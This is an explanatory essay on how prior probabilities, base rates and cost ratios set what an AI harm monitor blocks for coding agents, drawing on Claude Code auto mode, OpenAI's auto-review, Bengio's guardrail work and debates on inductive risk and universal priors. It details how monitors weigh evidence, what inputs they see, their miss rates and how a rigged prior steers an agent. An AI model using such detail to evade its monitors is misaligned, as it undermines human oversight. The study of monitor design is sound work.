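# Who chooses the prior: how starting assumptions about risk decide what an AI harm monitor blocks

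## What a prior is and how an AI harm monitor uses it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as running commands, editing files and sending data over a network. Some of these actions do damage. A person can approve each action before it runs, but agents now work for hours at a stretch, so developers have begun to hand the approvals to a second AI system, called a harm monitor. The monitor estimates how risky each proposed action is, then uses a rule called the guardrail to decide whether to allow or block it. The simplest guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a fixed blocking threshold.

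A monitor's estimate of the probability of harm depends on the evidence in the case, such as the wording of the command and what the user asked for. It also depends on the prior, which is the probability of harm the monitor starts from before it counts that evidence. Two monitors can give the same evidence the same weight and still make opposite decisions about a command because they started from different priors.

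### One deletion, two decisions

Suppose a user asks an agent to rebuild the test environment of a software project, and the agent asks to run a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. Most deletions like this are harmless, because test folders tend to hold files that the agent can generate again, but a few are disastrous. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that in September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit, in a post since deleted, that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had wiped out 48,218 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a test environment when it mistook Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere, for ordinary folders and followed them into live working files. The story rests on one person's account,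 but the mistake is easy to make.

A monitor facing the deletion command has to weigh two hypotheses, that the command is harmful and that it is harmless. Bayes' rule fixes how far the evidence should move it from one towards the other. In the odds form, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out, the rule is a single multiplication:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. The posterior is the probability of harm after the monitor has accounted for the evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the action is harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the action is harmless. If the folder contains links that lead outside the project, and such links turn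 up in 40% of harmful deletions and 2% of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 2, or 20.

With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the posterior odds are 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. With a prior of 1 in 100, they are 20 to 99, or about 17%. If the blocking threshold is 5%, the first monitor lets the deletion run and the second stops it.

| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior, likelihood ratio 20 | Decision at a 5% threshold |
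|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 0.2% | Allow |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 2% | Allow |
| 1 in 381 | 1 to 380 | 5% | On the line |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 17% | Block |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 69% | Block |

The same calculation shows how strong the evidence must be before each monitor blocks anything. Reaching 5% takes a likelihood ratio of about 53 from a prior of 1 in 1,000, but just over 5 from a prior of 1 in 100. Multiplying the prior odds by ten, before the monitor has read the command, has exactly the same effect as making the evidence ten times stronger.

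### Base rates and reference classes

The natural source for a prior is a base rate, the frequency of harm among actions of a given kind. Doctors also use base rates when they interpret diagnostic tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* gives an example in which the probability that a patient has a disease, before the test result is known, is the prevalence of that disease in the population.

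A base rate depends on its reference class, the group of past cases that someone has decided to count. Figures from OpenAI show how much the choice of group can change the rate. The company's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate reviewing agent approves or denies requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7.

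If we assume that all seven denials were correct and that nothing harmful got through, harm has a base rate of about 1 in 1,400 among all actions and about 1 in 100 among actions that leave the sandbox. With a likelihood ratio of 20 for the deletion command, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 1.4% from the first base rate, which is below the 5% threshold, and 16% from the second, which is above it.

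This particular conflict can be resolved by counting the boundary crossing only once. On the same assumptions, harmful actions are about 14 times as likely as harmless ones to leave the sandbox. A designer whose prior covers all actions can therefore treat the crossing as evidence and reach the higher figure, but one whose prior covers only boundary-crossing actions has already counted it and must not count it again.

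When reference classes overlap and nobody has data on the overlap, the data can't settle which class should set the prior. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a stock example from philosophy. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout there. The probability that he didn't pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is counted as an attendee, a scout or a Canadian. A deletion command raises the same problem. A monitor could group it with deletions in test environments, deletions in projects that have no remote backup, or commands from this version of the agent, and there may be no records of cases that fit all three.

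Machine learning does not remove the difficulty. Roth and Tolbert point out that training a model amounts to finding such groupings automatically. They are more hopeful about systems that make many predictions. If two models fit the data equally well but often disagree, the cases where they disagree form a new reference class, and outcomes in that class will show that at least one model is wrong. But this remedy needs many recorded outcomes, which are hard to collect because serious harm from agents is rare.

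Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated monitor gives actions a 2% probability of harm, about 2 in every 100 of them turn out to be harmful. Calibration also depends on a reference class, so a well-calibrated monitor can still be wrong about particular kinds of action. Suppose half of all deletions carry a 0.1% risk of harm and the other half 1.9%. A monitor that gives every deletion a 1% probability is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but its estimate is too high for the first half and too low for the second.

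### Explicit and implicit priors

In some proposed monitors, the prior is explicit. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start with a set of theories about how the world works and give each one a prior probability. Observations then raise or lower those probabilities. To judge an action, the monitor searches for a plausible theory that predicts a high risk of harm from it, and uses that theory to compute an upper bound on the probability of harm. The less prior probability the true theory received, the looser the bound. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* assumes a "sufficiently broad prior", and its experiments cover only toy settings in which a computer can do the Bayesian calculations exactly. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, is pursuing a guardrail of this kind.

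Today's monitors are language models that judge actions according to written instructions, or classifiers trained on labelled examples. No one writes a prior into them, but they still have one. If half of a classifier's training examples were harmful, it starts from a 50% chance of harm unless its developers correct for this. An output of 95% from such a classifier means odds of 19 to 1. If only 1 in 1,000 real actions is harmful, and the training examples were otherwise typical, the correct odds are 19 to 999, or a probability of about 2%.

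The prior is harder to locate in a language-model judge because it is spread over the model's training, its instructions and its threshold for blocking. The best-documented case is Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature in March 2026 and gave the mass deletion of files as its first example of a destructive action. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026) and announced the same default for most Claude apps in October.

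Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the monitor checks actions. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, skip the check, and so do edits inside the project folder. Most shell commands, including the deletion command, go to a language model with a long set of instructions. The model first answers only yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags the action, it rereads the same material with a different final instruction, reasons step by step and decides, and the published design does not use a probability of harm at any stage.

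A monitor's error rates roughly indicate how strong its verdicts are as evidence. In Anthropic's tests, the quick first pass blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The full process blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. A block therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 11 (93.4 divided by 8.5) if it comes from the first pass and about 200 (83 divided by 0.4) if it comes from the full process. The dangerous set held only 52 actions, all of which an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, so it excludes harm that nobody noticed.

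A ratio of 200 is strong evidence, but the probability that a blocked action is dangerous also depends on the base rate. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones, of which the monitor blocks 83. It also blocks about 400 harmless ones, so only 17% of its blocks stop something dangerous. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, that share falls to 2%. Security engineers met this problem long before AI agents existed. Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the limiting factor for a system that watches for rare attacks.

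The two passes use the same model and material, and only the final instruction changes, yet the share of harmless actions blocked falls by a factor of about 20. This isn't entirely a shift in the prior, because part of the drop comes from the extra reasoning, which makes the judge better at telling the cases apart. The two effects are difficult to separate from the outside. You also can't tell from a yes-or-no verdict whether a cautious monitor has a high prior or a low threshold, since either can produce the same verdict.

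Human reviewers have implicit priors too. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the routine permission prompts of a coding session. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. People who have just approved fifty harmless commands may have learned to expect another one, or they may be tired. The study's results fit either explanation.

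### Who makes the choices today

Someone has to make at least five choices before a monitor can rule on the deletion command.

| Choice | What it settles for the deletion command | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Which losses count, and whether the user's request excuses them | The developer; customers can add categories |
| Reference class | Which past actions the command is compared with | The developer, through training and test data |
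| Prior | How suspicious the monitor is before it reads the details | Nobody, as a number; the developer and customers, through written assumptions |
| Evidence model | What the monitor gets to read, and how much each detail counts | The developer |
| Blocking threshold | How much risk is enough to block | The developer, through instructions and tuning; customers can override it with fixed rules |

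The base rate of harm depends on how harm is defined. Anthropic graded real sessions on a severity scale where overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A higher cut-off for harm on that scale gives a lower base rate. Whether an action counts as harm also depends on whether the user consented to it. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, but it could have allowed the same command if the user had named those branches and asked for their deletion.

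Anthropic and OpenAI give their monitors different evidence. Claude Code's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the output of those commands, which keeps hostile text in a file or web page from influencing it. As a result, it would not see a folder listing that revealed the links in the deletion case. Anthropic has since made an exception by also giving the monitor the current state of the repository when a command could discard uncommitted work. OpenAI's reviewer receives tool outputs and can run read-only checks, though it rarely runs them, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

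The closest thing to a written prior in these products is a list of default assumptions in plain English. Anthropic's defaults treat a repository as private unless there are signs that it isn't, and treat any machine with "prod" in its name as sensitive. Customers can add to or replace these entries. A developer cannot delete an entry their organisation has imposed, but can add an exception that overrides some of its blocking rules. OpenAI open-sources its default policy and lets companies replace part of it. Individual users can write their own, but the company's version takes precedence if they conflict.

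So the developer of the agent usually makes most of these choices, and the paying customer adjusts them. A colleague whose files are behind one of those links has no setting to change. The agent can also contribute, since Claude Code will draft the description of the user's environment that its own monitor relies on. It bases the draft on the project's files and the commands it ran in recent sessions, and the user accepts or rejects the draft as a whole.

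## How the choice of prior sets the tolerance for risk

The 5% blocking threshold in the deletion example was arbitrary. To justify a threshold, a designer has to compare two mistakes: blocking a harmless action, which wastes someone's time, and allowing a harmful one, which may destroy their work. Once the designer assigns a number to how bad each mistake is, the threshold can be calculated. Changing the prior can have the same effect on what the monitor blocks as changing those numbers. A prior that looks like an estimate of how likely harm is may therefore be a decision about how much harm to tolerate.

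### From two costs to a blocking rule

Call the cost of blocking a harmless action B and the cost of allowing a harmful one L, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the posterior probability of harm is p, allowing the action has an expected cost of p × L, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Blocking is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × B. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × L leaves the posterior odds on the left and B / L on the right. B / L is the cost ratio, or k for short. Writing out the posterior odds by Bayes' rule turns the guardrail into:

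**block when prior odds × likelihood ratio > k**

Suppose a needless block wastes six minutes of the user's time and a harmful deletion takes ten hours to recover from. Then k is 1/100, and the monitor should block whenever the probability of harm exceeds about 1%. A 5% threshold implies a k of 1/19, so anyone who chooses it treats a harmful deletion as only 19 times as bad as a needless block.

When k is 1/100, a monitor with a prior of 1 in 1,000 needs a likelihood ratio of about 10 before it blocks, and a monitor with a prior of 1 in 10,000 needs a ratio of about 100. If a harmful deletion would waste a hundred hours instead of ten, k falls to 1/1,000 and the second monitor needs a ratio of only about 10.

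| Prior | Cost ratio k | Likelihood ratio needed to block (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1/100 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1/100 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1/1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1/10 | 10 |

The last column is k divided by the prior odds, so dividing the prior odds by ten raises it as much as multiplying k by ten. A developer who wants fewer interruptions can either claim that harm is rarer or admit to caring less about it, and the monitor will behave the same way for users in both cases.

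A single L can't represent harms of different sizes. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) gives a general rule for choosing between two acts, which is to multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the difference in value between the acts if it is true, then add the results. Suppose the loss from one needless block counts as 1 unit. If a deletion has a 1% chance of a 10-unit loss and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a 20,000-unit loss, allowing it has an expected loss of 0.1 + 2, or 2.1. Blocking it has an expected loss of about 1, so the monitor should block. If the chance of the larger loss is instead 1 in 100,000, the expected loss from allowing the deletion falls to 0.3, and the monitor should let it run. The decision in this example depends on the probability of the rarest outcome, which is the hardest to measure.

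### What decisions reveal about the prior

An outsider who watched a monitor for a year, knowing the exact likelihood ratio in every case and seeing every decision, might find that it blocks cases with a ratio above 10 and allows the rest. That threshold is the cost ratio k divided by the prior odds, and a value of 10 fits three of the four rows in the table and any number of other pairs of prior and cost ratio. Another year of watching would give a more precise estimate of the threshold but would not reveal the prior or the cost ratio separately. A real outsider knows even less, since the weight that the monitor gives to each piece of evidence is usually unknown too.

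Comparing different kinds of action helps only with an extra assumption. If the monitor needs a ratio of 10 to block a deletion and 100 to block a network request, it may be treating deletions as ten times as likely to be harmful, or as ten times as damaging when they are. Assuming the same cost ratio for both kinds of action would give their relative priors, but nothing in the decisions supports that assumption.

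Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out a theory that derives a person's probabilities and values together from their choices. But expected value depends only on the product of a state's probability and the value of the outcomes in that state. If a person treats rain as twice as likely relative to dry weather and halves the value of everything that happens in the rain, all their choices stay the same. Savage's theory arrives at a single set of probabilities by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane pointed out in 1990 that the axioms rule out only some of the ways a prize's value could vary between states, so choices alone don't determine the probabilities.

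The possible losses from a harm monitor's decision always depend on whether the action is harmful. A block is needless only if the action is harmless, and a destructive deletion can happen only if the action is harmful, so no single action can lead to both losses.

People often need the two numbers separately. In medicine, for example, a common view is that the doctor should supply the probabilities and the patient the values. A doctor who says only that an operation is "too risky" has merged the two, and a patient who fears complications less than the doctor does can't tell how far to discount the advice. An outsider can't work out both numbers from a monitor's everyday decisions alone, and also needs evidence such as stated probabilities to compare with outcomes or the monitor's responses to specially designed cases.

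### Inductive risk and Jeffrey's reply

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether a probability can be kept separate from a judgment about how bad an error would be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded, before the first atomic test, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive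 risk."

A guardrail is designed to accept or reject, so Rudner's argument applies to it directly. In this form, though, the argument is about the threshold, not the prior. It shows that k is a value judgment, which few people would dispute.

Jeffrey replied that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. Suppose tests on a sample give some probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. That probability may be high enough to justify inoculating a pet monkey but too low for a child. If the laboratory accepts or rejects the hypothesis once for everybody, its verdict will be wrong for either the physician or the vet. Using the strictest standard doesn't solve this, because that standard is wrong for everyone with less at stake. The laboratory should instead report the probability and let the physician and the vet each decide.

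The same reasoning applies to a monitor that serves many customers. One customer may run the deletion command on a disposable virtual machine, and another on a server full of hospital records. If the monitor reports a posterior, each customer can apply its own k. One body could also set the prior while another sets the threshold.

But this works only if the reported probability doesn't already include a margin for caution. Suppose harm actually occurs in 1 in 10,000 deletions and the hospital would normally set k at 1/100, so that blocking requires a likelihood ratio of 100. To be careful, the developer enters a prior of 1 in 1,000. The hospital doesn't know this and lowers k to 1/1,000 for the same reason. Either change alone would have lowered the required ratio to 10. Together they lower it to 1, so the monitor blocks every deletion unless the evidence suggests that it is harmless.

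Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report probabilities. He argued that stating that a hypothesis has probability p means accepting a second hypothesis, that its probability is p, and that accepting this one also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept the second hypothesis either. People do hold degrees of belief and act on them without first settling what those degrees are, so his answer is more than an evasion, though it can look like one.

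Parker (2014), in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, describes a newer version of Rudner's point. Any estimate of uncertainty is itself uncertain, so anyone who issues one has judged that the remaining error is too small or too harmless to matter. Parker reports that the philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts this argument works against Jeffrey, who held that people always have precise degrees of belief, which their bets reveal. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's result weakens that defence somewhat, because bets reveal beliefs only if the stakes are worth the same whichever way things turn out. Jeffrey was also cautious about this, and compared betting odds to a mercury thermometer, which is reliable only within a certain range.

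Jeffrey makes a concession in a footnote that is more damaging where a monitor is concerned. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had hoped that logic alone could determine the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. The calculation needs a function that assigns a degree of confirmation to every hypothesis on every body of evidence, including no evidence at all, so choosing the function means choosing a prior. Many such functions are possible, and Jeffrey notes that Carnap himself called the choice among them a practical decision. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore keeps values out of the step from prior to posterior, but it doesn't determine which prior to use.

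### Value judgments inside the estimate

Even a prior that comes from data depends on choices made while collecting the data. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, traces such choices through research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined their livers for tumours. A pathologist reread the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists reread them in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings gave different tumour counts, and the seven pathologists had to settle their disagreements by majority vote. After the 1990 reading, Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation.

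Some of the growths were borderline, and dioxin looks safer if pathologists call them all harmless than if they call them all malignant. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because the two higher doses left other liver damage visible on the slides. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider which error would be worse, one that harmed public health or one that made industries pay for needless regulation.

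Base rates for a monitor come from similar labelling. Suppose reviewers find 10 clearly harmful deletions and 30 borderline ones in a log of 10,000. The base rate is 1 in 1,000 if they count only the clear cases and 1 in 250 if they count both. With k at 1/100, the likelihood ratio needed to block is 10 with the first base rate and 2.5 with the second. A customer who receives only the finished base rate can't undo the reviewers' choice. Part of Douglas's answer to Jeffrey is that decision-makers can't apply their own values to choices they never hear about.

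Winsberg argued in 2012 that climate science involves too many such choices for anyone to list. As Parker reconstructs the argument, scientists derive probabilities of future warming from the spread of results across today's climate models. That spread depends on decades of decisions about which processes to add to the models and how. The evidence often did not settle these decisions, so views about which predictions matter, or which errors are worse, helped to settle them. Nobody can now work out how each decision shifted the final probability and correct for it. The same is true of the implicit prior of a language-model judge, which many people shaped for many reasons.

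Parker thinks Winsberg exaggerates the influence of values, partly because modelers often make choices for convenience. A team may add a process to its model because it already has the computer code, for example. That is fair, but a monitor's prior chosen for convenience still makes one kind of error more common than the other, whether or not anyone intended it. Parker also argues that cruder estimates remove much of the influence of values. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses the word "likely" for any probability from 66% to 100%, so somewhat different models would often have led to the same word.

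In 2013, the philosopher Gregor Betz defended value-free science by arguing that scientists can keep hedging a claim until it is as secure as the fact that coal burns. In his view, they can do this by giving a range, showing the results under several methods, or saying what follows if the reader accepts a certain rate of error. His main example was the IPCC's guidance to its authors on describing uncertainty. The reviewers of the 10,000 deletions could hedge in the same way by publishing both base rates and explaining the difference.

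Critics reply that advisers can't hedge without limit and still give advice. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the IPCC still has to translate its claims for its audience. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, repairs Rudner's argument along related lines. She generalises its assumption about the form in which scientists must report their results, so that the argument no longer depends on their giving a plain yes or no. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, hold that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. A scientist who hedges more will be wrong less often but tell people less, and the right balance depends on what the answer is for.

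Betz's advice works for a monitor's documentation, where a developer can publish both base rates and let readers compare them, but not for the guardrail itself, which has to allow or block each command. Suppose the prior lies somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 250, and the likelihood ratio for a command is 5. The posterior then lies between about 0.5% and 2%, a range that includes the 1% threshold. Someone has to decide in advance which end of the range to use in such cases, which means deciding whether it is worse to block a harmless command or to allow a harmful one.

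### When frequencies can check a prior

Some priors, however, are factual estimates rather than value judgments. Suppose a company has logged 100,000 deletions and everyone agrees on which 100 of them did harm. The estimated base rate is 1 in 1,000, and sampling error puts it between roughly 80 and 120 per 100,000. With k at 1/100, the likelihood ratio needed to block is between about 8 and 12.5, which leaves little room for personal preference about the prior. A developer who enters 1 in 10,000 to reduce interruptions has made a factual error that anyone can check against the log, and should have changed k instead.

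A log of 1,000 deletions with no harm doesn't firmly rule out a true rate of 3 in 1,000, because at that rate a log of that length would still show no harm about 5% of the time. It doesn't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 either. Depending on which of these rates is chosen as the prior, the likelihood ratio needed to block could be anywhere from about 3 to 10,000. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 harmless deletions in a row.

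Toxicologists had the same trouble with dioxin. Douglas notes that the Dow study used 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a tumour in one extra rat per hundred. The study found no significant effect at the lowest dose, which could mean that the dose was safe or that the study was too small. Some toxicologists assumed that every poison has a safe dose. Others assumed that dioxin acts like radiation, where any dose can cause cancer, though a small one rarely does. Both assumptions had respectable scientific support, and the tumour counts did not show which was right.

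When the record has too little evidence to set the prior, a developer may rely on expert opinion, convenience or caution. One way to detect caution is to ask whether the prior would change if the stakes changed but the record didn't. The probability that a batch of vaccine contains live virus is the same whether a child or a monkey is about to receive it. Similarly, a developer who learns that a server holds hospital records has a reason to lower k for that server, but no reason to raise the prior if deletions there go wrong no more often than elsewhere. A developer who raises the prior anyway is in effect adjusting the cost ratio.

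For cases where the prior is unknown, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst expected loss is smallest. He also proved that, under weak conditions, this amounts to using Bayes' rule with the least favourable prior, the prior under which the best policy's expected loss is largest.

In the deletion example, outside links appear in 40% of harmful cases and 2% of harmless ones. Suppose the monitor can block always, never, or only when it finds such links. If allowing a harmful deletion is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the least favourable prior is about a 1 in 62 chance of harm. If it is only 10 times as bad, the prior is about 1 in 7. These figures come entirely from the relative harm of the two errors and the quality of the evidence, not from any count of harmful deletions. In both cases the minimax monitor blocks nearly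 everything. Jeffrey called the minimax rule an unprofitable extreme of caution as a general policy, but allowed that it might suit some decisions.

A prior can pass the test of changing stakes and still contain a judgment about whose losses count. If 60 of the 100 harmful deletions in the log of 100,000 damaged only files belonging to people other than the user, a developer who counts everyone's losses gets a base rate of 1 in 1,000, while one who counts only the user's gets 1 in 2,500. Both figures are correct, and a monitor built on either could be perfectly calibrated for its own definition of harm. With k at 1/100, the first monitor needs a likelihood ratio of 10 to block a command, and the second needs 25. If a command's likelihood ratio is 20 under either definition, the first monitor blocks it but the second lets it run, and colleagues may lose any files linked from that folder.

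## Rules meant to produce a neutral prior

A log of past deletions that shows no harm can't settle the prior, so somebody has to choose one. Statisticians have long looked for rules for choosing a prior, so that two people who know equally little would start from the same one. In *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, Kass and Wasserman (1996) reviewed the many candidates and concluded that some are reasonable when data are plentiful, but that trusting any default is dangerous when data are scarce. A harm monitor usually has plenty of data on harmless actions and very little on harmful ones.

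### Indifference

The oldest rule, which goes back to Laplace, gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour one. A command is either harmful or harmless, so the rule gives a prior probability of harm of 1 in 2. With a cost ratio of 1/100, a monitor with that prior blocks a command unless the evidence favours harmlessness by at least 100 to 1.

Giving every possibility equal probability also makes the answer depend on how someone lists the possibilities. In an example that Kass and Wasserman repeat, if the options are life around the star Sirius or no life, the probability of life is 1/2. If the options are life, planets without life, or no planets, it falls to 1/3. Similarly, splitting "harmful" into recoverable and unrecoverable damage raises the prior for harm from 1/2 to 2/3. Kass and Wasserman don't think this matters much in practice, because scientists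 use their judgment to pick a sensible list. They may be right, but the rule was meant to make that judgment unnecessary.

A designer is more likely to apply indifference to the harm rate, the unknown long-run share of deletions that do damage. The prior is then a distribution over possible rates, and its average is the probability that the next deletion is harmful. One designer might spread the probability evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. Another, who thinks in orders of magnitude, might consider a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 as likely as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, which means spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the rate. Both are applying indifference, but their priors give the same ranges of rates very different probabilities.

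| | Uniform on the rate | Uniform on its logarithm, from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rate is above 1 in 10 | 90% | 17% |
| Chance that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Average rate | 50% | 7% |

The second prior needs a lowest possible rate, because zero has no logarithm. Moving that floor from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion raises the prior probability of a rate below 1 in 1,000 from 50% to 67%. After 10,000 harmless actions in a row, the updated average harm rate is about 1 in 41,000 with the higher floor and about 1 in 109,000 with the lower one. Berger (2006), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, warns that results can depend heavily on bounds like this, which people often choose without much thought.

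### Jeffreys, reference and maximum-entropy priors

In 1946 Harold Jeffreys (not the Jeffrey who replied to Rudner) proposed a rule that gives the same answer on either scale. It uses the Fisher information, written I(p), which measures how well data can distinguish a rate of p from rates close to it:

**prior density at p ∝ √I(p)**

For a harm rate p, the Fisher information I(p) is 1 / [p(1 − p)], so Jeffreys' rule gives a prior density proportional to 1 / √[p(1 − p)]. A designer who applies the rule to the logarithm of the rate and converts back gets the same prior. It gives a 2% chance to rates below 1 in 1,000, about twenty times as much as the uniform prior does. But it still puts half its probability on rates above 50%, though nobody believes that most deletions are harmful. Researchers have also argued over uniform and Jeffreys priors when estimating how much the climate warms if carbon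 dioxide doubles (*Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity*).

Jeffreys modified his own rule because it gave results he found unacceptable for measurements with an unknown average and an unknown spread. He also changed his view of what such rules achieve. In 1931 he wrote that anyone who assigned a different probability on the same data was "simply wrong". By 1955 he allowed that several methods might turn out equally good, and that an international agreement could then choose one, as it does for units of measurement.

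José-Miguel Bernardo's reference priors, introduced in 1979, are meant to let the data dominate as much as possible. The statistician imagines an experiment and asks how far it would move the prior, on average. The reference prior is the one that the experiment would move furthest as the number of observations grows without limit:

**choose the prior that maximises the expected value of log(posterior density / prior density)**

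In *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors*, Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009) made this idea rigorous and derived an explicit formula for the prior. For a single unknown such as a harm rate, the formula normally gives the Jeffreys prior again. With several unknowns, the statistician has to rank them by importance, and different rankings generally lead to different priors.

The maximum-entropy rule, which Edwin Jaynes developed, picks the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. If πᵢ is the probability of possibility i, the rule maximises

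**entropy = −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ**

With no facts to fit, maximum entropy gives equal probabilities, so it has the same problem with Sirius. It can also conflict with Bayes' rule. Suppose all we know about a die is that its average roll is 3.5. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. If we then learn that the roll was odd, Bayes' rule gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each. But if we add the odd roll as a second fact and maximise entropy again, the probabilities are 22%, 32% and 47%, because the average still has to be 3.5. For a continuous unknown such as a harm rate, maximum entropy also needs a baseline distribution from which to measure spread. Kass and Wasserman consider choosing that baseline almost as hard as choosing a prior.

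### Description length and the choice of language

A description-length prior, the kind LawZero uses in its guardrail work, gives weight to whole theories about how the world works. If the shortest program that computes a theory's predictions is L bits long, then

**prior weight = 2^(−L)**

Each extra bit halves the weight, so a theory that needs ten more bits than its rival gets 1/1,024 of the rival's weight.

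A prior that favors shorter programs depends on the programming language. One theory might be that a deletion command stays inside its folder, and another that it follows links out of the folder and destroys live files. If the second theory takes ten more bits to write, the prior odds of harm are 1 to 1,024. In a language with a built-in instruction for following links, the two programs might be equally long, and the odds would be even. If blocking a safe command is 1/100 as bad as allowing a harmful one, this change lowers the likelihood ratio needed to block from about 10 to 1/100, so the monitor would block even when the evidence favors the safe theory by almost 100 to 1.

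The invariance theorem limits this effect. If a translator lets language X run programs written in language Y, anyone can convert a program from Y to X by putting the translator in front of it. The shortest program in X is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest in Y, where c is the length of the translator:

**L in language X ≤ L in language Y + c**

The constant c is the same for every theory. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains why this is reassuring for pure prediction. When a program generates the sequence being predicted, changing the language changes the bound on wrong predictions only by a constant. But even a 20-bit translator can change a theory's weight by a factor of about a million, and a fixed number of extra mistakes can still do serious harm if each one destroys a database.

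The problem is worse for a system that acts. Leike and Hutter proved that an unlucky or malicious choice of the language used to describe environments can make the theoretical agent AIXI follow almost any policy, including doing nothing. AIXI, which Hutter defined and no computer could fully run, considers every environment a program could produce. It weights these environments with a universal prior, such as one based on description length, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

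Leike and Hutter start with a policy they want the agent to follow. They define a trap, an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. They then design a programming language in which the trap has a very short program, so that it gets almost all the prior weight. An agent with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects more than some small reward, ε, from doing so. Experience doesn't correct the prior, because the trap and the normal environment look identical to an agent that never deviates, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. By choosing a bad enough policy, Leike and Hutter can push the agent's score on a standard measure of general intelligence close to the lowest possible.

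The rigged language can satisfy a rule that allows only languages with short translators to and from some reference language. When ε is 1/1,000, the translator that runs ordinary programs in the rigged language needs only about 10 bits. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the policy, which is short if the policy is to do nothing. Someone must also choose the reference language. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify a natural one from how easily languages simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution.

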